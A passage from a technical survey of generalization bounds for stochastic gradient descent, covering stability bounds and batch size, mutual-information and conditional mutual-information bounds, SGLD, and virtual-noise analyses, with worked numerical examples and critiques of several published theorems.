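If SGD starts close to a good solution, it has less to learn from the training set and should depend less on any single example. Kuzborskij and Lampert (2018), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved this for a single pass through shuffled data, where every step uses a fresh example. They assume a Lipschitz, smooth loss and gradient noise of variance at most σ². For convex losses and steps of size c/√t, their stability parameter is of order

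√(c(F(w₁) − F*)) T^(1/4)/n + cσ√T/n

where w₁ is the starting point and F* is the lowest achievable expected loss. After a full pass, the first term is of order n^(−3/4) and the second is of order n^(−1/2). A good start therefore helps only if the gradients are not too noisy. With substantial noise, the second term dominates, and the rate is the same as that of Hardt and colleagues.

For non-convex losses with steps of size c/t, Hardt and colleagues' bound depends on the smoothness constant β, which is the greatest curvature of the loss anywhere. Kuzborskij and Lampert replace β with a quantity that depends on the average curvature at the starting point, plus a correction for the initial loss and the gradient noise. Starting in a flat region with low loss therefore gives a smaller bound. They suggest using this to choose which of several pretrained models to start from. In the convex case,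 this means choosing the model with the lowest training loss.

They tested the non-convex formula on a convolutional network with 18,000 parameters, trained on MNIST. It gave values about ten times smaller than the formula of Hardt and colleagues, and starting from partly trained networks lowered them further. However, the experiment does not satisfy the theorem's conditions. They used c = 0.001 and estimated β at 1,692, but the theorem requires c to be at most 1/β, or about 0.0006. A second condition is far stricter, limiting c to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a run of 1,000 steps. At that value, SGD would hardly move. The experiment therefore compares two formulas but does not give a guarantee for the network.

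### What changes with larger batches

So far, every step has used a single example. With a larger batch, the replaced example appears in more steps, but it has less influence on each. The two effects cancel for a convex, L-Lipschitz, β-smooth loss with η ≤ 2/β, as Nikolakakis and colleagues show. For batches of b distinct examples drawn at random, the argument runs as follows:

1. With probability 1 − b/n, the batch does not contain the replaced example. Both runs take a gradient step on the same average loss. This average is convex and β-smooth, so the distance between the runs does not grow.
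2. With probability b/n, the batch contains the replaced example. If the second run used the first run's batch, the distance would again not grow. Its actual step differs from that one in a single gradient out of b, which adds at most 2ηL/b to the distance.
3. The expected growth per step is therefore at most (b/n)(2ηL/b) = 2ηL/n, which does not contain b.

Adding up T steps and multiplying by L gives

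E[gap] ≤ 2L²ηT/n

With a fixed number of steps, then, the batch size has no effect on the bound. With a fixed number of epochs, T = Kn/b, and the bound becomes

2L²Kη/b

It is proportional to η/b and does not shrink as n grows, because over K epochs SGD uses the replaced example about K times, each time with weight η/b, whatever the size of the training set.

An experiment on 1,600 networks, described in a later section, covers ratios b/η from 80 to 32,000. For K = 200 and L = 1, the formula gives 5 at the lowest ratio and 0.0125 at the highest. These values show only that the formula's result falls as b/η rises. They are not valid bounds for the networks, because a network's loss is not convex and its gradients can have norms far above 1.

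The actual gap can follow the same trend as the upper bound. For any L and β, and for learning rates up to 1/β, Nikolakakis and colleagues construct a convex problem in which the expected gap is at least L²ηT/(2n), a quarter of the upper bound. The earlier one-parameter example, with loss Lsw and random signs s, has an expected gap of exactly L²ηT/n for every batch size. With K epochs this equals L²Kη/b, so the gap falls as b/η rises. However, every w in this example is equally good on new data, so changing b/η does not change performance there. A bound on the gap can therefore be correct, and even tight, without predicting which batch size gives the best test accuracy.

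Nikolakakis and colleagues prove the upper bound for any batch selection rule that does not depend on the data, including a fixed order, reshuffling and full-batch gradient descent. At each step, the batch contains b of the n training examples, so exactly b of the n single-example replacements affect it. Averaging over the replacements therefore gives the same result as averaging over random batches. They conclude that random batches do not improve the worst-case generalization gap for convex losses. The comparison uses the same number of steps for each method, so full-batch descent computes n/b times as many gradients as SGD with batch size b. The theorem does not cover methods that choose examples by their current loss.

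Batch size does affect the variability of the result. When SGD draws examples with replacement, the number of times it uses the replaced example over K epochs has mean K and variance about K. The distance between the two runs is at most 2Lη/b times this number, so its mean square is at most (2Lη/b)²(K² + K). *Stability and Generalization for Minibatch SGD and Local SGD* (Lei, Sun and Liu, 2023) proves a version of this bound in which the training loss along the path replaces the Lipschitz constant. The paper separates the mean from the variance and shows that only the variance term shrinks with b when the number of steps is fixed.

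The table compares the effect of batch size on four stability bounds. The last two rows come from Nikolakakis and colleagues. In the strongly convex case, γ is the strong-convexity constant and L bounds the gradients along the path. In the non-convex case, the loss is Lipschitz and smooth, and step sizes are at most C/t with C < 1/β.

| Quantity | Order of the bound | Larger b, fixed steps T | Larger b, fixed epochs K |
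|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, convex loss | L²ηT/n | No change | Falls like 1/b |
| Root-mean-square distance, convex loss | Lη(√(T/(nb)) + T/n) | First term falls | Falls like 1/b |
| Gap, strongly convex loss | L²/(γn) | No change | No change |
| Gap, non-convex loss | T^(Cβ)/n | No change | Falls like b^(−Cβ) |

None of the four bounds rises with b.

### Batch size and excess risk

A user who has to choose a batch size needs a bound on the excess risk, which includes the optimization error. For convex, smooth, non-negative losses, Lei, Sun and Liu show that larger batches can reach the same excess risk in proportionally fewer steps, a property they call linear speedup. If F(w*) is at least 1/n, they choose

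η = b/√(nF(w*)) and T of order n/b

The excess risk is then of order √(F(w*)/n) for every batch size up to √(nF(w*))/(2β). With n = 50,000, F(w*) = 0.1 and β = 1, the largest such batch has about 35 examples, and one epoch takes about 1,400 steps instead of 50,000. The ratio b/η stays at about 71 over this range because the learning rate grows in proportion to b.

Batches above this limit would need a learning rate above 1/(2β), which the theorem does not allow. If F(w*) is below 1/n, larger batches bring no speedup because the gradients near the solution have so little noise to average out.

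Their bound also shows what happens with other ratios and more epochs. Substituting T = Kn/b leaves b and η in the formula only through b/η. Apart from constants, and with a starting distance of 1 from w*, the two leading terms for large ratios are

K F(w*)/(b/η) + (b/η)/(Kn)

The first term comes from gradient noise and instability, and it falls as b/η rises. The second is the error from stopping before the optimum, and it rises with b/η because a run with a high ratio moves less in K epochs. Their sum is smallest when b/η is about K√(nF(w*)), which is about 14,000 for K = 200 and the numbers above. Convex theory therefore predicts that large batches can hurt when the number of epochs is fixed, but only through undertraining. Undertraining cannot explain the experiments in which large-batch runs did worse on the test set even after their training loss had stopped falling.

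How far one can raise the learning rate with the batch size also depends on how similar the examples are. Yin, Pananjady and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Diversity*, compare the gradients of each example at two parameter settings w and w′. With uᵢ = ∇ℓ(w; zᵢ) − ∇ℓ(w′; zᵢ), they define

B = n Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖² / ‖Σᵢ uᵢ‖²

If all the uᵢ are equal, B is 1. If they are orthogonal to each other, B is n. For a convex, Lipschitz and smooth loss, and b above 1, the bound 2L²Kη/b holds as long as every pair w and w′ satisfies

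η/b ≤ 2/(β(1 + 1/(n − 1) + (b − 1)/B))

With β = 1 and B = 100, the largest permitted learning rate is 2 for a batch size of 1 and about 100 for a batch size of 100, but only 182 for 1,000 and 198 for 10,000. Up to a batch size of about B, one can therefore raise η almost in proportion to b and keep b/η nearly constant. For larger batches, b/η has to rise.

This is because different examples limit the step size in different directions. If their gradients change in unrelated directions, the average loss has much lower curvature than any single loss, so larger steps remain stable. Averaging does not reduce the curvature when all the examples are alike, and the limit stays at about 2/β.

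Yin and colleagues prove that B is at least of order d for linear models whose inputs are d random signs, provided that n is at least d. The probability that this bound fails shrinks exponentially with n. Dropout and Gaussian noise added to the gradients also increase gradient diversity, but they may slow training.

The condition on B must hold with very high probability over the draw of the training set. If it fails with probability p, the bound gains a term np times as large as the original. For n = 50,000, p has to be well below 0.00002 for this term to be negligible. Lei, Sun and Liu point out that the bound is otherwise vacuous. Their own bounds avoid this problem by keeping η below a fixed limit for every batch size.

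### Momentum, homogeneous networks and rounding

Work from 2026 extends stability bounds to training methods closer to those used in practice. Lei and colleagues prove that momentum increases the bound on ε by a factor of at most order 1/(1 − m)^(3/2), where m (β in their paper) is the fraction of the previous step that it carries over. For m = 0.9, a common value, this expression is about 32. They assume a convex, smooth, non-negative loss and one example per step, but no Lipschitz constant. For the most common form of momentum, the learning rate must be at most (1 − m)²/((1 + m)(3 − m)) divided by the smoothness constant. With m = 0.9 and a smoothness constant of 1, the limit is 0.0025.

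Much of the increase comes from larger steps. With momentum, each gradient eventually moves the parameters by η/(1 − m) times its length, so m = 0.9 multiplies the effective learning rate by ten. For the same effective learning rate and the same training losses along the path, momentum raises the bound on ε by a factor of about 4.9 after one epoch, but only about 1.2 after 200. With the best learning rates, the excess risk is of order √(F(w*)/n) with or without momentum. These results concern average data, so they do not contradict the exponential instability of Nesterov's method, which occurs for specially constructed datasets and full gradients.

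For non-convex training of homogeneous networks of degree H, Ma and colleagues permit step sizes of order t^((H−4)/2), which can stay constant when H = 4. The effective step on the unit sphere still shrinks like 1/t, because the weights shrink during training. They shrink because the loss function, max(0, −yŷ) for a label y and a prediction ŷ, penalizes wrong predictions in proportion to their size and so pushes the weights towards zero. One can set H by normalizing the weights of all but the last H layers. Ma and colleagues also remove the Lipschitz assumption by using a form of on-average model stability.

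Rounding can make the batch size matter even at a fixed number of steps. Shin and Park (2026), in *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters*, study convex, L-Lipschitz, smooth losses when a computer stores parameters on a grid and rounds every update to the nearest grid point. In full-batch gradient descent, replacing one example changes the average gradient by at most 2L/n. If the update lies close to a rounding threshold, this change can move it by a whole grid step, and this can happen again at every later step. In their example, a random dataset lies close enough to a threshold with probability of order 1/√n. For a fixed learning rate and grid spacing, the worst-case gap is then of order T/√n instead of T/n, which is a factor of about 224 for n = 50,000.

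SGD with b = 1 avoids this problem because an update changes directly only when SGD picks the replaced example. With a single parameter, its stability bound remains of order T/n. With two or more parameters, the best possible bound is of order T²/n, which is better than the full-batch rate only for runs shorter than about √n steps. The lower bound for full-batch descent applies when a typical update is at least about half the grid spacing, and it shrinks as the grid gets finer. Random rounding that is correct on average removes the thresholds but can add an error that grows with the number of parameters.

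The advantage of small batches also depends on the budget. One epoch is one step of full-batch descent but n steps of SGD with b = 1. If the number of epochs is fixed, the single-parameter bounds are therefore of order K/√n for full-batch descent and K for SGD, so the larger batch again has the smaller bound.

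## Mutual-information bounds and SGD with added noise

Mutual-information bounds limit the generalization gap by how much information the trained parameters contain about the training examples. If they contain almost none, training cannot have fitted the accidental features of those examples. The amount of information depends on the data distribution, including the labels, so unlike uniform stability, it can be small for true labels and large for random ones.

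### KL divergence and mutual information

The KL divergence measures how much a distribution P differs from a distribution Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if P and Q are equal, and infinite if some outcome has positive probability under P but zero probability under Q. For continuous distributions, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum.

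The mutual information I(W;S) compares the actual joint distribution P of the learned parameters W and the training set S with a distribution Q, under which W and S are independent but have the same marginal distributions as under P.

Suppose the training set is a single fair bit z, and the algorithm returns w = z with probability 0.9 and the other bit with probability 0.1. The two matching pairs (w, z) have probability 0.45 each and the two mismatched pairs 0.05 each, whereas under independence all four would have probability 0.25. The mutual information is therefore

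0.9 log(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 log(0.05/0.25) = 0.368 nats

The mutual information would be log 2, or 0.693 nats, if the algorithm always copied the bit, and zero if it ignored the bit. Suppose the loss is 0 if w equals the example and 1 otherwise. Then the expected training loss is 0.1, the expected loss on new data is 0.5, and the gap is 0.4.

### From information to the generalization gap

Russo and Zou (2016) bounded the gap by mutual information for finite sets of parameter settings, and Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended the result to continuous parameters. They assume that the loss is R-sub-Gaussian for every w, which means that

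E[exp(λ(ℓ(w; z) − F(w)))] ≤ exp(λ²R²/2)

for every number λ. A loss between 0 and 1 satisfies this with R = 1/2. The bound is then

|E[gap]| ≤ √(2R² I(W;S)/n)

The proof uses the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which holds for any two distributions P and Q and any function h for which the terms are finite:

KL(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[h] − log E_Q[exp(h)]

1. Let P be the actual joint distribution of W and S, and let Q make them independent. The left side is then I(W;S).
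2. Let h = λ(F(w) − F_S(w)), which is λ times the gap. Its average under P is λE[gap].
3. Under Q, the parameters have nothing to do with the training set. For any fixed w, F(w) − F_S(w) is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, so the expectation of exp(h) is at most exp(λ²R²/(2n)). This holds for every w and therefore also on average over w.
4. Together these give I(W;S) ≥ λE[gap] − λ²R²/(2n). The right side is largest at λ = nE[gap]/R², where it equals nE[gap]²/(2R²). Solving for the gap gives the bound.

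In the one-bit example, the bound is 0.43 and the actual gap is 0.4.

For a loss in [0,1] and n = 50,000, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 if W contains no more than 1,000 nats of information about the training set, or 0.02 nats per example. The same inequality gives the minimum information needed to produce a given gap. If the gap of about 90 percentage points on random labels is typical for that CIFAR-10 network, its parameters must contain at least 81,000 nats about the training set. For the gap of 14 points on true labels, the minimum is only about 2,000 nats.

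The guarantee is much weaker for a single run. Xu and Raginsky show that with probability at least 1 − δ, the absolute gap is at most

√((8R²/n)(I(W;S)/δ + log(2/δ)))

With 1,000 nats and δ = 0.01, this is 2, so a bound that is useful for the average gap is vacuous at 99% confidence.

### Why the information can be infinite

Suppose the data are continuous and SGD starts from a fixed point. For a given training set, SGD can end at only finitely many points, one for each sequence of minibatches. Over all training sets, however, W usually has a continuous distribution, which gives each of those points probability zero. The KL divergence, and therefore the bound, is then infinite.

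Rounding the parameters makes the mutual information finite, but it can still be large. A parameter stored in 32 bits can hold up to 22 nats, so the CIFAR-10 network's 1.65 million parameters can hold up to 37 million. This gives a bound of about 19 on a generalization gap that cannot exceed 1.

The mutual information I(W;S) can be infinite even when the gap is small. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, consider estimating the mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian with variance s² in each coordinate. The learned W is the average of the n examples, and the loss is the squared distance from W to an example. The gap is exactly 2s²d/n, yet I(W;S) is infinite because the training set determines W.

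### Information about single examples

Bu and colleagues avoid this problem by considering each example separately. The gap is an average over the n training examples, so we can apply the theorem to each one as if it were a training set of size one:

|E[gap]| ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ √(2R² I(W;zᵢ))

This bound is never worse than the original. Because the examples are independent, the mutual information between W and each example, summed over the examples, is at most I(W;S), and the average of the square roots is at most the square root of the average.

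In the Gaussian example, the randomness of the other n − 1 examples obscures the contribution of any single one, so I(W;zᵢ) = (d/2) log(n/(n − 1)), or about d/(2n). The squared loss is not sub-Gaussian for all w, but a more general version of the theorem applies and bounds the gap by about s²d√(2/n). For s = d = 1 and n = 50,000, the bound is 0.0063, while the true gap is 0.00004.

The square root causes most of this difference. Wu, Manton and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors*, point out that the single-example bound shrinks like 1/√n here, while the gap shrinks like 1/n. Under a further condition on the loss, they obtain bounds that shrink as fast as the mutual information.

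### Information about pairs of examples

Another remedy limits how much there is to reveal. In *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020), Steinke and Zakynthinou imagine drawing 2n examples, arranging them in n pairs and tossing a fair coin for each pair to decide which member goes into the training set. The conditional mutual information (CMI) is the information that W reveals about the coin tosses to someone who already knows all the pairs. It cannot exceed n log 2, the information in n fair coins, even when I(W;S) is infinite. For a loss in [0,1], the bound is

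E[gap] ≤ √(2 CMI/n)

CMI is closely related to membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine which examples a model was trained on. *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* (Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues, 2020) shows that a small CMI limits how well any such attack can work, and proves that CMI is never larger than I(W;S).

A finite CMI does not guarantee a useful bound. When the CMI is at its maximum of n log 2, the bound is 1.18, which is vacuous. For n = 50,000, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 only if the CMI is at most 250 nats, less than 1% of the maximum.

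The original bound for a loss in [0,1] is √(I(W;S)/(2n)), so this CMI bound is smaller only if CMI is less than a quarter of I(W;S). In the one-bit example, the two members of the pair are equal half the time, and W then carries no information about the coin. CMI is therefore 0.184 nats, half of I(W;S), but the CMI bound is 0.61 instead of 0.43. Haghifam and colleagues improve the CMI bound by treating each pair separately and taking the square root before averaging over the possible pairs, which brings the value back to 0.43.

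### Splitting the information over the steps of SGLD

These definitions do not tell us how much a training run reveals, because nobody knows the data distribution. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, found a way to limit it when every step adds Gaussian noise. Their main example is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD):

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜgₜ + ξₜ

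where each coordinate of ξₜ is an independent Gaussian with variance σₜ². They assume that no gradient has norm above L and that the choice of minibatches does not depend on the parameters. The loss need not be convex or smooth.

1. The final parameters are part of the whole path, so they cannot reveal more about S than the path does. The path depends on S only through the minibatches, so it cannot reveal more about S than about them.
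2. The chain rule for mutual information splits the information in the path into one term per step. Each term is the information that wₜ₊₁ reveals about the current minibatch to someone who knows wₜ.
3. Each step acts as a Gaussian channel, a signal with Gaussian noise on top. The signal is ηₜgₜ, whose norm is at most ηₜL. Among all distributions with a given mean square, a Gaussian has the greatest entropy, which limits the information from one step to (d/2) log(1 + ηₜ²L²/(dσₜ²)) for d parameters. This is at most ηₜ²L²/(2σₜ²).
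4. Adding up the steps and inserting the total into the gap bound gives

|E[gap]| ≤ √((R²/n) Σₜ ηₜ²L²/σₜ²)

If the sum is 1,000, R = 1/2 and n = 50,000, the bound is 0.071. A run of 100,000 steps reaches this sum if ηL/σ = 0.1 at every step, which means the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation ten times the length of the longest possible gradient step.

The same argument covers averages of the iterates or any other function of the path. For a noisy form of momentum, the bound is larger by a factor of √2.

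With constant η and σ, the bound after T steps is R(ηL/σ)√(T/n). For fixed T, it does not depend on the batch size b, because an average of b gradients with norms up to L also has a norm of at most L. With K epochs, T = Kn/b, and the bound becomes R(ηL/σ)√(K/b), which falls as b grows but no longer shrinks as n grows.

SGLD usually ties the noise to the learning rate through σ² = 2ητ, where τ is the temperature of the added noise, a separate quantity from the noise scale η/b of the minibatches. With K epochs, the bound is then

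RL √(K/(2τ(b/η)))

Like the convex stability bound, it falls as b/η rises.

This bound, unlike the non-convex stability bound, does not depend on the smoothness constant. With step sizes of 0.1/t, half a million steps, L = 1 and σₜ² = ηₜ, it is 0.0026, about a fifth of the smallest value in the earlier table for SGD without noise. But in a network with 1.65 million parameters, the noise moves the parameters by about 1,500, while all the gradients together can move them by at most 1.37.

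### Measured gradient differences in place of L

The largest possible gradient norm of a deep network, L, can be very large or infinite. In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019) replace L with quantities measurable during training.

Negrea and colleagues imagine an observer who knows the order of the minibatches and every training example except example j. Before each step, the observer predicts the next parameters of SGLD. If the minibatch does not contain example j, the prediction is exact apart from the added noise. Otherwise, the observer uses the average gradient of the other n − 1 examples in place of the unknown gradient. The error ξₜ in the predicted minibatch gradient, which they call the incoherence, is then 1/b times the difference between the gradient of example j and that average.

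The actual step and the prediction are Gaussians with the same variance and slightly different means, so the KL divergence between them is ηₜ²‖ξₜ‖²/(2σₜ²). Adding up the steps gives

E[gap] ≤ E √(R² Σₜ ηₜ²‖ξₜ‖²/σₜ²)

The published constant is smaller by a factor of √2 because the paper uses half the correct KL divergence between the two Gaussians. The error does not affect the rates.

The sum has no factor of 1/n in front, but most of its terms are zero because example j appears only about Tb/n times over T steps. If its gradient typically differs from the average by Δ, the bound is of order R(ηΔ/σ)√(T/(bn)). With T = 100,000, b = 128 and ηL/σ = 0.1, this is 0.006 instead of 0.071, even if Δ is as large as L.

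The bound now depends on the batch size b at a fixed number of steps. A larger batch includes the unknown example more often but gives it less weight, and because the weight is squared, the bound falls like 1/√b. With a fixed number of epochs, it falls like 1/b. Measuring the gradients makes the bound smaller but moves its dependence on batch size even further from the experimental trend.

In experiments by Negrea and colleagues on several datasets and architectures, the squared incoherences were 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the squared gradient norms in earlier bounds. Since the bounds take a square root, this makes them 10 to 100 times smaller if everything else is equal. The new bounds also remained non-vacuous for many more epochs. They were tightest for small learning rates and high temperatures, but Negrea and colleagues warn that SGLD has difficulty reaching a low training error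 at these settings.

Haghifam and colleagues then combined this method with CMI. Their observer knows both members of every pair and all the coin tosses except one, so only two training sets are possible. Each training step gives the observer evidence about which one was used. Once the observer is certain, the predictions are exact and later steps add nothing to the bound. An observer who weighs the evidence perfectly can gain at most log 2 nats of information, however long training lasts.

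In an experiment on Langevin dynamics, the full-batch version of SGLD, the bound never exceeded 1, even when the model overfitted severely. Every step used the whole training set, so the experiment provides no evidence about batch size.

### Noise as a source of stability

Noise can also improve stability bounds for non-convex losses. When SGD passes close to a ridge between two local minima, replacing one training example may push a noiseless run over the ridge and into a different minimum. Mou, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning*, call this fence-sitting. With Gaussian noise, the side on which the run ends up is largely random, and the probabilities are nearly the same whether or not the example is replaced. The distributions of the final parameters therefore remain close, although two individual runs may still end far apart.

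For an L-Lipschitz loss, Mou and colleagues obtain a stability bound of order

(1/n)(k₀ + L√(Σₜ ηₜ/τ))

where k₀ is the number of steps before ηₜL² falls below τ. With n = 50,000, L = 1, τ = 1/2 and 500,000 steps of size 0.01, this is about 0.002 before constants. The bound of Pensia and colleagues gives 0.16 for the same run. In exchange, the stability bound covers only the final parameters and requires uniform sampling, as Pensia and colleagues note. Li, Luo and Qiao, in *On Generalization Error Bounds of Noisy Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Learning* (2019), follow up this work. According to Negrea and colleagues, they obtain a bound with the same 1/n rate that uses average squared gradient norms instead of L along the path, but only for learning rates that are small compared with the temperature.

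Both bounds grow with the summed step size. Mou and colleagues avoid this in a PAC-Bayes bound for training with the penalty (μ/2)‖w‖². The penalty keeps pulling the parameters towards zero, so the influence of each step fades exponentially. With high probability over the training set, the gap is at most of order

√((1/(τn)) Σₜ ηₜ e^(−μAₜ/2) E‖gₜ‖²)

where Aₜ is the sum of the step sizes after step t. If the mean squared gradient stays at G², the sum approaches 2G²/μ, and the bound levels off at G√(2/(μτn)). With μ = 0.01, τ = 1/2 and G = 1, this is 0.09 for a run of any length. *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings* (2021) also provides bounds that do not grow with T.

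Earlier work by Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky relied on SGLD approaching an equilibrium distribution. Mou and colleagues object that the resulting bounds depend exponentially on the number of parameters, and Negrea and colleagues doubt that SGLD gets close to equilibrium in practice.

The table compares the bounds at a constant learning rate and temperature, without constant factors.

| Bound | Order | Larger b, fixed steps T | Larger b, fixed epochs K |
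|---|---|---|---|
| Pensia and colleagues | RL√(ηT/(τn)) | No change | Falls like 1/√b |
| Negrea and colleagues | RΔ√(ηT/(τbn)) | Falls like 1/√b | Falls like 1/b |
| Mou and colleagues, stability with ηL² < τ | (L/n)√(ηT/τ) | No change | Falls like 1/√b |
| Mou and colleagues, PAC-Bayes, long runs | G/√(μτn) | Falls if G falls | Falls if G falls |

In the last row, G² is the squared norm of the full gradient plus a noise term of about 1/b times the variance of single-example gradients. Larger batches therefore reduce G, unless they also lead training to parameter values where the gradients are larger.

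### What the noise costs

Every bound in the table improves as the temperature rises, but the noise also keeps SGLD from settling at a minimum. For a convex, L-Lipschitz loss with d parameters, Pensia and colleagues bound the optimization error of the averaged iterates by

D²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2 + dσ²/(2η)

where D is the greatest possible distance from the starting point to a minimizer of the training loss. The first two terms are the usual ones for SGD. The last is the cost of the noise, and with σ² = 2ητ it equals dτ. This estimate is not far off. On a quadratic loss that curves in every direction, SGLD with small steps and full batches eventually stays about dτ/2 above the minimum on average.

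At τ = 1/2, as in the previous examples, the training loss of a model with 1,000 parameters could increase by up to 500. Limiting the increase to 0.01 would require τ = 0.00001. With this τ and 500,000 steps of size 0.01, the bound of Pensia and colleagues would be 35, which is vacuous for any loss in [0,1].

Adjusting the learning rate and noise together helps, but the number of parameters still matters. With the choices that Pensia and colleagues recommend, the expected excess risk is at most

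2DL √(1/(2T) + (R/(DL))√(d/n))

For D = L = 1, R = 1/2 and the same n and T, this is 0.09 with one parameter and 0.53 with 1,000. The stability bound for SGD without noise was 0.0065 in any dimension. Adding noise therefore gives a worse guarantee for convex losses, and its theoretical advantage is limited to non-convex ones.

### Noise that exists only in the proof

Noise used only in the analysis would not increase the training loss. Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2025) proposed a bound of this kind for ordinary SGD in *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning*. In the proof, their method, T2pm-SGD, adds a fresh Gaussian vector with variance σₜ² per coordinate to the parameters at each step and discards it before the next, so the noise never accumulates.

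Their bound has two parts. The flatness term measures how much the perturbation changes the final loss, and it is of order σ² if the loss has bounded average curvature. For a loss with absolute value at most c₀, the trajectory term is at most

(c₀c₁/n) √(2 Σₜ ηₜ²/σₜ²)

where c₁ limits how far the gradient of a replaced example can be from the mean gradient, on average. At a fixed number of steps, the trajectory term is of order 1/(nσ). Setting σ to n^(−1/3) balances the two parts, and Xiong and colleagues give the total as n^(−2/3), with no dependence on b. With a fixed number of epochs, T grows with n, and the same formula gives only (nb)^(−1/3), which again falls as the batch grows.

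They computed the bound for a small fully connected network on MNIST and a version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.005. The bound, like the measured gap, stayed roughly level during training, while a bound with accumulating noise kept rising. Wider networks gave smaller bounds on MNIST, but more filters gave slightly larger ones on CIFAR-10. They did not test different batch sizes.

However, the theorem for bounded losses cannot be correct as stated. The earlier one-parameter example with loss sw, where s is a random sign, becomes a counterexample if the loss is made constant beyond w = ±500. With n = 50,000 and 10,000 steps of size 0.01, SGD starting at zero stays within ±100, so the expected gap is still ηT/n = 0.002. With σ = 100, the flatness term is negligible because the loss is a straight line almost everywhere the noise reaches. The trajectory term is 0.00014 for c₀ = 500 and c₁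 = 1, so the claimed upper bound is about 14 times smaller than the gap.

The error comes from subtracting the old noise. The proof treats this noise as independent of the perturbed parameters, but those parameters contain it. Subtracting it reveals the exact SGD path again, with all the information the noise was supposed to hide. The n^(−2/3) rate is therefore unproven, and the level curves in the experiments do not support it because they only evaluate the formula. In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021), Neu and colleagues instead let the virtual noise accumulate from step to step, which preserves the chain-rule argument but makes the flatness term larger.

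## Mutual-information bounds for ordinary SGD

Adding virtual noise, which exists only in the proof, extends mutual-information bounds to ordinary SGD. These bounds are small if the gradients vary little along the path and the loss is flat around the final parameters. Many researchers attribute the good results of small batches to flatness, but for a fixed number of epochs, the basic versions of these bounds decrease as the batch size grows.

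### A noisy copy of the path

The method comes from *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*. The proof follows a second path, which starts where SGD starts and takes the same steps plus noise:

w̃ₜ₊₁ = w̃ₜ − ηₜgₜ + εₜ

Each coordinate of εₜ is an independent Gaussian with variance σₜ². The gradient gₜ is always the gradient at the real parameters wₜ, not at the noisy parameters as in SGLD, so w̃ₜ = wₜ + ξₜ, where ξₜ is the sum of the noise so far.

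The proof, slightly shortened, has four steps. W is the real output, and W̃ = W + ξ is the noisy one.

1. The gap of W equals the gap of W̃ plus a correction. The correction is the amount by which the noise raises the training loss minus the amount by which it raises the expected loss on new data.
2. The basic information bound limits the gap of W̃ to √(2R² I(W̃;S)/n), and the chain rule splits I(W̃;S) into one term per step, as for SGLD.
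3. Each term is the information that the next noisy step reveals to an observer who knows the noisy path so far. Without knowing the training set, this observer can predict the gradient as ∇F(w̃ₜ). The information in the step is then at most ηₜ²E‖gₜ − ∇F(w̃ₜ)‖²/(2σₜ²).
4. The prediction has two sources of error. The minibatch gradient differs from ∇F(wₜ), and ∇F(wₜ) differs from ∇F(w̃ₜ).

Neu and colleagues state the result as

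|E[gap]| ≤ √( (4R²/n) Σₜ (ηₜ²/σₜ²) E[Vₜ + Γₜ] ) + |E[ΔF − ΔF_S]|

with the following quantities:

- Vₜ = ‖gₜ − ∇F(wₜ)‖² is the squared deviation of the minibatch gradient from the gradient of the expected loss.
- Γₜ = ‖∇F(wₜ) − ∇F(wₜ + ξₜ)‖² is the sensitivity of that gradient to the accumulated noise.
- ΔF = F(W + ξ) − F(W) is the change that the noise causes in the expected loss, and ΔF_S is the corresponding change in the training loss.

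The square root applies to the trajectory term, which sums over steps, but not to the flatness term. The theorem states a constant of 4. The published proof supports only 8, but the four steps above give 2, so the theorem holds as stated.

If the accumulated noise has variance s² in each coordinate and s is small, the flatness term is about s²/2 times the difference between the Hessian traces of the training loss and the expected loss. The trace is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. A sharp minimum therefore does not increase the flatness term if it is equally sharp on new data.

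More noise lowers the contribution of Vₜ but raises Γₜ and usually the flatness term. The theorem holds for every noise schedule fixed in advance, so one can choose the schedule that gives the smallest bound without retraining, whereas SGLD must be rerun for each new schedule.

For the flattened linear loss that contradicted the T2pm-SGD theorem, total noise with standard deviation 100 gives a valid bound of 4.5, but the true gap is only 0.002.

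### Rates for a single pass

Neu and colleagues work out the bound for a β-smooth loss when SGD uses every example exactly once. If the gradients of single examples have variance at most v, then Vₜ is at most v/b on average. With d parameters and constant η and σ, the bound is of order

√( (R²η²T/n)(β²dT + v/(bσ²)) ) + βdσ²T

They consider two cases:

- With b constant, T of order n and η = 1/n, the choice σ² = n^(−4/3) makes both the v term and the flatness term of order n^(−1/3). The paper prints σ instead of σ² here, but with that choice the v term would grow like n^(1/3).
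- With b and T of order √n and η = 1/√n, the choice σ = 1/√n makes every term of order n^(−1/2).

For n = 50,000, these rates are 0.027 for b = 1 and 0.0045 for b = 224, excluding constants, which include the number of parameters. Both cases have the same summed step size, and the same noise scale because b/η is of order n in each. If ηT stays at 1 and b varies between these cases, the rate is (nb)^(−1/3). Beyond b = √n, the rate stays at n^(−1/2) because the sensitivity term does not depend on b.

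The first case needs a learning rate of 0.00002. At the more usual η = 1/√n, the sensitivity term does not shrink with n. If the loss is also L-Lipschitz, stability gives a faster rate for the same schedules. With ηT = 1, the growth recursion bounds the gap by 2L²(e^β − 1)/(βn), which is of order 1/n. However, this bound grows exponentially in β, and e^β is about 22,000 for β = 10. The virtual-noise bound grows only polynomially in β and needs no Lipschitz constant.

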